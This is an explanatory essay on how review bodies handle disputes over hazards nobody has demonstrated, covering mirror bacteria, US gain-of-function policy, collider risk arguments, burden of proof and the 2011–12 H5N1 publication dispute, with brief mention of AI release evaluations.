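# How review bodies settle disputes with researchers about hazards nobody has yet demonstrated

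## What these disputes are and who takes part

A review body is a committee, agency or officer that decides, or advises on, whether work may proceed, be published or be released. Much of the work these bodies review involves dangers already known from experience. Sometimes, though, the researchers think the feared harm is unlikely, and neither side can cite a past case because the harm has never occurred. Biologists and their funders have had such disputes for well over a decade. Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem when they have tested a new model and must decide whether to release it.

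A good first case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of known life. Known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and have right-handed DNA. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued against doing so in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The 38 signatories, some of whom had once hoped to make such an organism, concluded that it would probably evade many immune defences in humans, animals and plants, and that they could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of species. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

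Zhu (2025), whose group at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror-image proteins, DNA and RNA, takes the other side. He regards a mirror bacterium as hypothetical and far beyond present science, and he thinks hard limits on basic research are premature. He objects to restrictions on the chemistry that comes long before such a bacterium, and he isn't asking for permission to build one. The obvious experiment is to make the bacterium and see what it infects, but that would create the hazard the committee fears.

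### Hazard, risk and the work in dispute

People on both sides of these disputes tend to use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, but WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) distinguishes them. A hazard is an object or situation that could cause harm, while risk takes into account how likely and how severe that harm would be. In WHO's example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus is a hazard, but it poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

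An undemonstrated hazard is a possible source of harm that has a plausible mechanism but that nobody has ever observed causing that harm. Its likelihood therefore can't be calculated from past cases. An insurer can count past fires, but nobody has made mirror bacteria, so any estimate of their danger has to be inferred from separate facts, such as what immune cells do with mirror proteins and what nutrients a pond contains. This uncertainty matters a good deal when the harm would be large. To use invented figures, if an escape would kill a million people, a probability of one in a million gives one expected death, and a probability of one in a hundred gives ten thousand. Two competent people can look at the same evidence and arrive at those two estimates.

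Much of the biology in dispute is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Plenty of this research is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin, but the disputed kind may make a pathogen more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for what it calls "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The term covers work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, and that could also seriously damage society. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, so on federal funding the government has sided with Adamala and her colleagues.

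Dual use is a different worry, because the work may be safe in the hands of the people doing it but somebody else could use the results to do harm. In a 2012 statement, members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on such matters, defined dual use research as research that could serve good or bad purposes (reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013). That definition covers an enormous amount of science, so policy concentrates on dual use research of concern (DURC), life sciences research whose results somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The NSABB members were writing about two papers on bird flu, where the experiments were already complete and the dispute was over publication.

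In AI, the corresponding evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. In the go/no-go decision that follows, the developer releases, restricts, delays or stops the model. Safety engineers have brought the older vocabulary to AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a model is safe, also defines a hazard as a potential source of harm.

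Unlike the mirror bacterium, an AI model already exists when testing starts. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate them. One difficulty is that capabilities are often discovered only after release. Safeguards can also fail, and one competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in public use. A clean evaluation result is therefore some evidence of safety, but a developer and a sceptical reviewer would argue about how strong that evidence is.

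### Proposer, reviewer, decider

Each of these disputes involves a proposer who wants to do, publish or release something, a reviewer who assesses the danger, and a decider who says yes or no. Under the July 2026 US policy, a different party holds each role. The lead researcher proposes the project and must state in writing whether it falls under the rules. A new federal panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), then reviews proposals that might fall under them, using a risk-benefit assessment that the researcher prepared with a local committee called an institutional review entity (IRE). The agency that would fund the project decides whether to approve it.

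One body often holds more than one of these roles, and that can change the result. WHO's glossary describes a local biosafety committee as an independent review group that reports to senior management, which makes it an adviser. In the United States, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) must approve certain research before it goes ahead. The CDC (2025), the US public health agency, published minutes from its own committee that list the action on one project as "Approve as written", so that committee was both reviewer and decider. An AI developer that proposes a release, runs the evaluations and makes the final decision holds all three roles.

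A decider can also control a reviewer by choosing which cases it sees. An article in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, points out that under earlier US policy the funding agencies chose which experiments went to the special review panel. The panel saw only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Its decisions cannot show whether dangerous proposals were rare or whether agencies with an interest in funding the work seldom referred them.

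A decider may ignore an advisory body's opinion, whereas a binding body's decision holds unless someone with the power to overturn it does so. NSABB is advisory. When it objected to the bird flu papers, the government passed its views to the authors and the journals as "non-binding recommendations", and the editors remained free to publish. The ITPRB is also advisory, at least on paper, since its "final recommendation" is meant to inform the agency's decision. An advisory body's influence depends on whether the decider would find it awkward to be seen ignoring the advice, which written rules seldom determine.

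### Four kinds of disagreement

A dispute over an undemonstrated hazard may be about the facts, how much risk is acceptable, whether a rule covers the work, or who has the authority to decide. These kinds of dispute are easy to confuse because nearly everyone prefers to argue as though the disagreement were about the facts.

Adamala and her colleagues point to experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up by immune cells and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Zhu answers that a whole mirror bacterium would also contain glycans, complex carbohydrates whose handedness is less uniform, so it might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins or DNA do alone. Laboratories can study this question safely. Adamala and her colleagues propose research on how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and they note that none of it requires a living mirror organism.

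A second factual dispute is over whether mirror bacteria could survive in the wild. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American for *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" there. Many of the 38 had thought much the same, because they expected the bacteria to find too little food of the right handedness. They changed their minds after working out that nutrients with no handedness are common enough to live on. Evidence can therefore change people's views in this dispute, but experiments on molecules and nutrients will reduce the uncertainty about what a complete organism would do without removing it.

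People can agree on the facts and still disagree about acceptable risk. The 38 think a mirror bacterium is at least a decade away, and see that time as a chance to act before anyone has much to lose. Zhu also thinks it is far off but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the same reasoning could have led people to ban alternating current long before any city had electricity. He would wait until somebody assembles a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts, and then consider rules against harmful mirror organisms. Ellington is blunter, weighing "a mostly unknown threat 30 years from now" against the good that researchers can do today.

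Measurements of immune response cannot determine how many future lives should count against how many drugs now. WHO defines acceptable risk as risk that "is considered acceptable" in view of the expected benefit, but it sets no threshold and does not say who decides. Data could end the dispute by showing that mirror bacteria are harmless, since nobody would then need to decide how much danger to tolerate. Any result short of that would give the two sides a better estimate of the risk, but they would still disagree about whether to accept it.

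The new US policy shows how a dispute about coverage can arise. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it possible but highly unlikely. The policy attaches no figure to either phrase. Suppose a virologist and her review committee agree that an experiment has a one in five hundred chance of producing a more transmissible strain. They could still disagree about whether that chance is non-trivial, and measuring it again would not settle the question. Somebody has to interpret the words, most naturally whoever wrote them or has the job of applying them.

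According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new US policy for high-risk pathogen research, about half of the 40 projects that the US government halted in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function research concern tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which officials presumably know. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen work, criticizes the policy's wording because he thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice.

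Disputes about authority can continue after the parties agree on everything else. Suppose a company that takes no federal money sets out to build a mirror organism. The 2026 policy describes that work as dangerous, but because it operates through federal funding, it can only "strongly encourage" the company to adopt equivalent oversight. According to its first footnote, stopping all such research in the country would require further legislation. An experiment proving mirror bacteria lethal would strengthen the case for a law, but the policy still would not bind the company. Authority is even weaker across borders. Several US funders have said that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while the UK's main public research funder, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse.

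### When a mechanism has worked

A mechanism for handling these disputes might be a panel, a moratorium, an appeal or a condition in a grant. It worked if it produced a decision in time to be useful, the decision held up against later evidence, the losing side complied, and the reasons were on record.

How soon a decision must come to be useful depends on the work. The 2026 policy asks the ITPRB to finish within 90 days where practicable, and within 30 for urgent cases. Meanwhile the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, is keeping all projects it has identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research on hold until it has written its own detailed requirements, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. For the scientists concerned, a pause with no end date has much the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has had to justify it.

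Whether a decision holds up against later evidence is the hardest test to apply, because the absence of disaster proves so little. If an approved line of work carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, ten years would still pass without one about 90 per cent of the time (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904). A decade without a catastrophe therefore barely distinguishes that work from work with no danger at all. Refusals are even harder to test, because the work is never done and its results can't show that anyone was wrong. It is fairer to check the reasoning. If a committee refused because it believed that mirror molecules escape the immune system, later studies of those molecules can help show whether that belief was sound.

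Compliance is easier to see, although it can have several causes. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules may lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for life sciences money for up to five years, so a laboratory may obey a decision it thinks is foolish. The objectors may also lose, when a body approves work they wanted stopped. In either case, the test is whether the parties act on the decision or take the dispute to another funder, journal or country.

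Outsiders can check how a dispute was settled if the review body records its reasons. The ITPRB must report publicly each year on its recommendations, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets, and NIH requires biosafety committees to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025. A line reading "Approve as written" meets the letter of such a rule but gives only the outcome. To assess the committee's judgment, a reader also needs to know what it thought might go wrong and why it thought the risk was worth taking.

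## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

A committee can hear all the evidence about an undemonstrated hazard and still not know who is right. It has to decide anyway, and the result may then depend more on its rules than on the science. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. The default outcome is what happens to the work while the dispute is unresolved.

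Suppose a virologist proposes an experiment, and her committee ends up 80 per cent sure that it is safe enough. If she bears the burden of proof and the standard is "more likely than not", she wins. If the standard is "beyond reasonable doubt", she loses on the same evidence. If the committee must instead prove beyond reasonable doubt that the experiment is too dangerous, she wins again. The default outcome also matters, whoever bears the burden. If work may continue during eighteen months of argument, she can finish the experiment before anyone rules on it.

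Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, gives examples from American law. A pesticide maker must show that its product will not have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", and it cannot sell the product until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agrees. For ordinary industrial chemicals, the law in force when Sachs wrote required the EPA to prove "unreasonable risk" before restricting them. Although the two tests use nearly the same words, a substance that nobody had studied could be sold as an ingredient in cookware but not as a pesticide. Congress changed the default for medicines in 1962. Until then, a new drug application counted as approved unless the government issued an order against it. Since then, the company has had to wait for the government to approve it.

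A rule must also say what the side with the burden has to prove. People often confuse this with the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. A committee could demand overwhelming evidence for a modest claim, such as that a risk is below one in a hundred, or fairly weak evidence for an extreme one, such as that a risk is below one in a billion.

### How a large loss makes a small probability decisive

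The simplest way to set the acceptable risk is to compare the expected harm with the benefit. Let B be the benefit of the work, C the cost of the harm if it happens, and p the probability that it happens. Refusing the work brings neither the benefit nor the harm. Going ahead brings B and, with probability p, costs C, so on average it is worth B − pC. That is better than nothing only if

p × C < B, or equivalently p < B/C.

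Suppose a vaccine study would save 100 lives (the figures are invented). If the worst accident would kill 1,000 people, the study is worth doing as long as the chance of that accident is below one in ten. If the accident would kill a million, the limit drops to one in 10,000, and if it would kill six billion, to one in 60 million. A committee that puts the chance of an accident at one in a thousand should approve the study in the first case and refuse it in the other two, even though it trusts the laboratory equally in all three.

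Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied this kind of arithmetic to a real experiment. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States smashes atomic nuclei together. Before it started up in 2000, some people feared it might destroy the Earth. The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz concluded in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that it was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", and put the risk over ten years at less than 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied that figure by six billion people, a step De Rujula called "absurd", and got up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that nobody would have authorized a collider that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, so the figure alone could not justify going ahead.

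The figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, as Kent stressed, and the true risk might well be zero. He tests a bound by asking whether one would still go ahead if the true risk were that high. This demanding test in effect puts the burden of proof on the researchers. British rules on nuclear waste set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of certain accidents, which would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent scaled that limit to the whole human population and got about one in 10^15 per year. Counting future generations lowered it to one in 10^22.

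Some of the people Kent consulted objected that he had counted the experiment's potential harm and left out its benefit. He partly agreed, since a discovery in basic physics might save a great many lives. But the decision rule needs benefit and harm in the same unit, and nobody can say how many lives a discovery about quarks is worth. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a rule that avoids this problem by accepting an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent was unpersuaded. He pointed out that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for saying that far more die of natural causes.

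*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment that discusses AI, takes its title from the principle that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the probability that deserves attention. One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. The paper replies that this objection has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer the objection more generally. Dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for ending the world, so one might as well fear that *not* dropping it would do so, and the two fears cancel. This answer no longer works once somebody has proposed a plausible mechanism, and the committee then has to estimate the probability of the harm.

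### What a clean record proves

Researchers often answer such worries by pointing out that they have done similar work many times without an accident. Some simple mathematics shows how much this proves. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, then n independent trials will all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

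n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p, the upper limit on the rate of harm, is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n trials without harm give p ≈ 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand such trials therefore show, with that confidence, that the rate of harm is below about 3 in 1,000. The 95 per cent level is a convention, and at 99 per cent the 3 becomes about 4.6.

Drug researchers routinely use this "rule of three". *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients who took it. If none had developed liver trouble, the researchers could have been 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. Because the rule gives an upper bound, it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*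 notes.

A clean record seldom settles a dispute about catastrophe, because the decision rule and the bound together require so many trials. The hypothetical vaccine study needed an accident probability below one in 10,000 if the worst accident would kill a million people. To show that from experience alone, the laboratory would need about 30,000 trials without an accident. If the worst accident could kill six billion, it would need about 180 million.

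Even those figures are reliable only if somebody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A laboratory that never tests its staff for infection can be infecting them without any infections appearing in its records. The past trials must also resemble the new one. A committee can learn very little about a strain that spreads more easily from a thousand uneventful experiments with ordinary flu.

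### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When the record is too short, researchers have to argue from theory, and the probabilities that come out can be extraordinarily small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, spoke of a probability below one in 10^40 that black holes made in a collider would cause a disaster. Ord and his co-authors ask what such a number means. They say it gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument is sound, whereas a decision-maker needs the probability all things considered. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

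P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. For that reader, the chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was flawed.

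One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientists make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because their model neglected what one form of lithium would do, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

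For middling probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The paper that makes this argument accepts that it also applies to itself. It calculates that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the remaining 10 per cent raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

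The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Nearly the whole answer in the example comes from that number, which the authors simply assumed. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, only double the report's figure. Finding a flaw in a proof of safety only returns the estimate of danger to what it was before anyone offered the proof. That estimate may be very low if the mechanism is far-fetched. It would be a good deal higher for mirror bacteria, because experiments on mirror proteins already support part of the mechanism.

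A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and his co-authors also suggest having a "red team" argue for the danger while a "blue team" attempts an objective assessment, with each team criticizing the other in turn.

### Two colliders as a test

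The fear at RHIC concerned strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues gave two reasons for dismissing this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which the laboratory commissioned. The first was that strange matter would have to be stable, hold together in tiny lumps, carry a negative charge and form in the collider, and they thought each of these unlikely on theoretical grounds. The second was that cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon without destroying it.

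Cosmic-ray collisions differ from those planned at RHIC, however. RHIC would collide gold, and its head-on collisions would leave slower debris than cosmic rays do. The reviewers' upper bounds on the risk ran from about 2 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on how pessimistically they treated these differences. In the first version of the review, they described even the 1 in 10,000 bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Multiplying that bound by a world population of 6 billion, a kind of calculation De Rujula disliked, gives up to 600,000 expected deaths.

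After Kent complained, the reviewers tightened their bounds tenfold, removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They now relied on theory for their case. But as Kent understood it, the government had authorized the collider partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorization again. He later noticed that the reviewers had in effect used 1/n as the upper bound on the rate of disaster after n trials without one, where the 95 per cent rule gives 3/n. The Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving at the rates they treated as excluded.

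Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had used a different record, the rate at which stars explode. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance that something is wrong. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. After allowing for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound, so correcting the flaw did not reveal any danger.

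*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, recounts how the argument that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) posed no danger from black holes changed repeatedly. In 1999 the reviewers of another collider, RHIC, had called an accelerator powerful enough to make a dangerous black hole "a pipe dream". Two years later theorists calculated that, if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. A CERN panel answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 two physicists, one of whom had helped to establish the theory, wrote that whether real black holes evaporate "remains an open question".

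Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, gave a series of arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, cosmic rays must have been making them for billions of years, and any with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth without doing visible harm. If they are neutral as well, dense stars such as white dwarfs would have stopped them. Any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see the stars.

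Ord and his co-authors admired this design because each layer still offers protection if the one before it fails, but they did not think it settled the matter. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw is only one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They knew of no argument showing that it was.

The record supports the concern that safety arguments are often flawed. Within five years, new theoretical work had undermined one safety argument about black holes and cast doubt on its replacement, a far worse rate than one in a thousand. The record is weaker evidence of how dangerous those errors were, since each time a better argument reached the same conclusion. That may be because the colliders were safe, or because the reviewers were looking for that answer, as four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review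 worked at CERN.

Some evidence favours the first explanation. By 2008 Ellis and colleagues could compare the assumptions of the RHIC review with RHIC's own data, which existed only because the collider had been running. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, fitted the same model as collisions between gold nuclei, and the speeds of the particles supported what the reviewers had assumed about strangelets.

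### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Many environmental treaties and declarations deal with this kind of uncertainty through the precautionary principle, which comes in several versions. The Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, contains a weak one. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An activity threatens serious or irreversible damage.
2. Scientists are not certain that the damage will occur.
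3. Lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such damage.
4. So a government may take those measures now.

This removes an excuse for doing nothing. It does not oblige anyone to act, and it leaves open who must prove what. The strong form that Sachs defends goes further:

1. An activity poses a serious threat to health or the environment.
2. Scientists do not fully understand the threat.
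3. In such cases the government should regulate the activity by default.
4. Those who want the activity can overcome that default by proving that the risk is acceptable.
5. So if nobody can prove anything, the regulation stays.

The strong form thus fixes the burden of proof and the default outcome, which could be a ban or a warning label. It lets legislators choose the standard of proof. A 1994 declaration by a European conference on the seas also set that standard, and put it close to certainty. Under the declaration, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

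In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak form of the principle as a truism but rejects the strong form because it forbids everything. If we must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, he argues, we must often avoid regulation too, since it can also cause harm. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps other patients from getting good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Expensive limits on arsenic in tap water could drive people to private wells that contain more arsenic. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one of the risks and ignore the rest.

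Sachs replies that Sunstein has attacked an extreme version, which demands regulation of any "possible" risk even on speculative evidence. That is fair, but it only narrows the objection, because allowing research and refusing it can both pose serious threats. A dangerous flu experiment, for example, might also lead to a vaccine. His better reply is that the strong precautionary principle is a rule about who must prove what. A law can let the proponent win by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the proponent can then cite the harm of refusing as part of the case. Such a rule always gives an answer, even when the evidence is inconclusive.

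He adds that the United States has approved drugs and pesticides this way for decades and that its drug industry has flourished, so the principle does not paralyse. But Sunstein's complaint about drugs is that patients go without them while the regulator waits, and the industry's success does not show how those patients fared.

### The researcher's burden or the reviewer's

The burden should arguably fall on the researcher because she can usually produce the evidence most cheaply, and she has no incentive to do so if ignorance works in her favour. Sachs points out that under the old chemicals law, the EPA lacked basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in household products. Another reason is that a mistake could harm other people beyond any compensation. Johnson (2016) explains in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that someone who floods a neighbour's land can pay damages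 afterwards, but no payment could make up for millions of deaths. Johnson also distrusts proposers as judges of their own risks. US regulators often act against private firms over a one in a million chance of killing a single person, yet a government laboratory started RHIC after reviewers were comfortable with an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth.

The best reason to put the burden of proof on the reviewer is that a researcher can never refute every story about how an experiment might cause harm. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz admitted that somebody could always invent an "ad hoc" hypothesis to get around their argument, for instance that strangelets stop growing just when they reach the mass of the Earth, so that no star would show the damage. An objector who has to prove nothing can keep inventing such hypotheses indefinitely. Refusals also harm the people whom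 the forbidden experiments would have saved, although nobody can name them. And a ban can prevent researchers from collecting the evidence that would justify lifting it, as it would have done with RHIC's data on copper.

In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because even defenders of strong precaution require the objector to present some evidence first. Sachs would not restrict an activity without credible evidence of a serious risk, and Sunstein notes that nobody thinks one person's alarm is enough. The objector must show a plausible mechanism before the researcher has to answer it. The researcher also needs to know what would count as an answer. Kent wanted the limits on acceptable risk agreed well before any particular experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. As far as he could tell, nobody had seriously asked, before RHIC started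 up, how small the risk needed to be.

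## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

Kent complained that nobody had seriously asked, before RHIC started up, how small the risk from the collider needed to be. In 2011 the question of risk came even later for bird flu research. Two teams had already made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, and had sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*, when a review body first considered whether somebody might misuse the work, so it could only advise on who should be allowed to read about it.

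H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began devastating flocks in 1997. It rarely infects people and hardly ever passes from one person to another. It often kills the people it does infect, although scientists disagree about how often. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 confirmed human cases and 340 deaths by January 2012, a fatality rate of 59 per cent. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate too high, because people with mild infections never go to hospital and so nobody counts them. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota and a member of NSABB, replied that studies of antibodies in blood supported a rate between 30 and 80 per cent.

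Nobody knew whether the new viruses would spread among people. Flu researchers regard ferrets as the best animal model, but the Red Deer Advocate, a Canadian newspaper, explained that a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people, and that a human test would be unsafe and unethical. The obvious experiment is also ruled out for mirror bacteria.

### Reviews that raised no objection

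In 2006 NIH asked a panel of experts to set priorities for bird flu research, and the panel called for experiments on how H5N1 might start to spread from person to person. NIH then funded several, including one by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, said he and his colleagues paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that dual use concerns "didn't really surface".

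They could have checked the proposals against the seven kinds of experiment that a National Academies committee had said in 2004 deserve scrutiny because somebody might misuse the results. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired NSABB during the dispute, said the H5N1 work involved at least two of them, since both teams had set out to change which animals the virus could infect and to make it more transmissible. NSABB had also recommended in 2007 that the government help institutions report such risks early, and that it work out how to restrict the publication of sensitive results. Scientists resisted the extra procedures, and officials did little about either recommendation.

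NSABB could review a project only when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, asked it to. HHS asked in the autumn of 2011. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who was on the board at the time, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that the request came after the White House's national security staff had seen the manuscripts and raised concerns.

### The advice to redact

Eight NSABB members received the manuscripts on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. They also interviewed Fouchier by video for 45 minutes, according to The Independent's *Controversial bird flu research set for publication*. On 21 November they unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without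 the methods and data that would let others repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would still receive the withheld details. The board had never before recommended withholding anything from a scientific paper.

Board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 statement, which the National Academies reprinted. They had found that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". They admitted that the harm was hard to assess, since it depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people and on how well the public could cope with an outbreak. They gave no probability for it. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had at first disliked the idea of redaction but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

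Osterholm argued for caution, saying several times that "you can't unring a bell". A journal that withholds a method can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. That is a good reason to wait when delay does little harm. But it applies to every paper, so the board still needed a reason to think that these two were unusually dangerous.

Neither NSABB nor the government could make the journals comply. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts that in 2005 HHS asked another journal not to publish a paper on how terrorists might poison the milk supply, and the editors published it anyway. This time both journals held off, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

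Nobody had a plan for distributing the details. Keim said that working one out was "not our job" and suggested that it might be HHS's, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. HHS said in December that the government was working on it. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, later told a congressman that the government had never needed such a system before (quoted in Pandemic Information News, *White House Responds to Congressman's Questions About H5N1 Flu Papers*, 2012). NSABB had given officials four years' notice by asking in 2007 for a way to restrict publication.

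### The pause and the meeting in Geneva

On 18 January 2012, eighteen virologists at US universities wrote to the board asking it to reconsider its advice (CIDRAP News, *US virologists ask NSABB to reconsider H5N1 decision*, 2012). Two days later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. NIH and the CDC said they would observe the pause too.

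The signatories stopped work while insisting that it was safe and important. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, until the original 39 signatories and one new one declared it over. While the dispute lasted, the default was no further experiments and no publication, which the researchers and the journals had chosen without any order from the government.

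WHO held a meeting on the papers in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that it invited 22 people, most of them flu researchers. The participants read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security and heard from both teams. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, because nobody had a practical way to send the details to health workers in many countries while keeping them secret. Some participants added that competent scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new.

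The participants preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. They also wanted the pause on experiments to continue until the authorities had decided on the safety conditions for further work.

The two panels considered different questions, so the second did not simply overrule the first. NSABB had considered whether full publication would do more harm than good, and had assumed that somebody else could arrange limited access. WHO had told the participants in Geneva to leave aside the wider social concerns and look for practical answers about access to the results and the handling of the viruses. They therefore had to consider how limited access would work, and they concluded that it would not.

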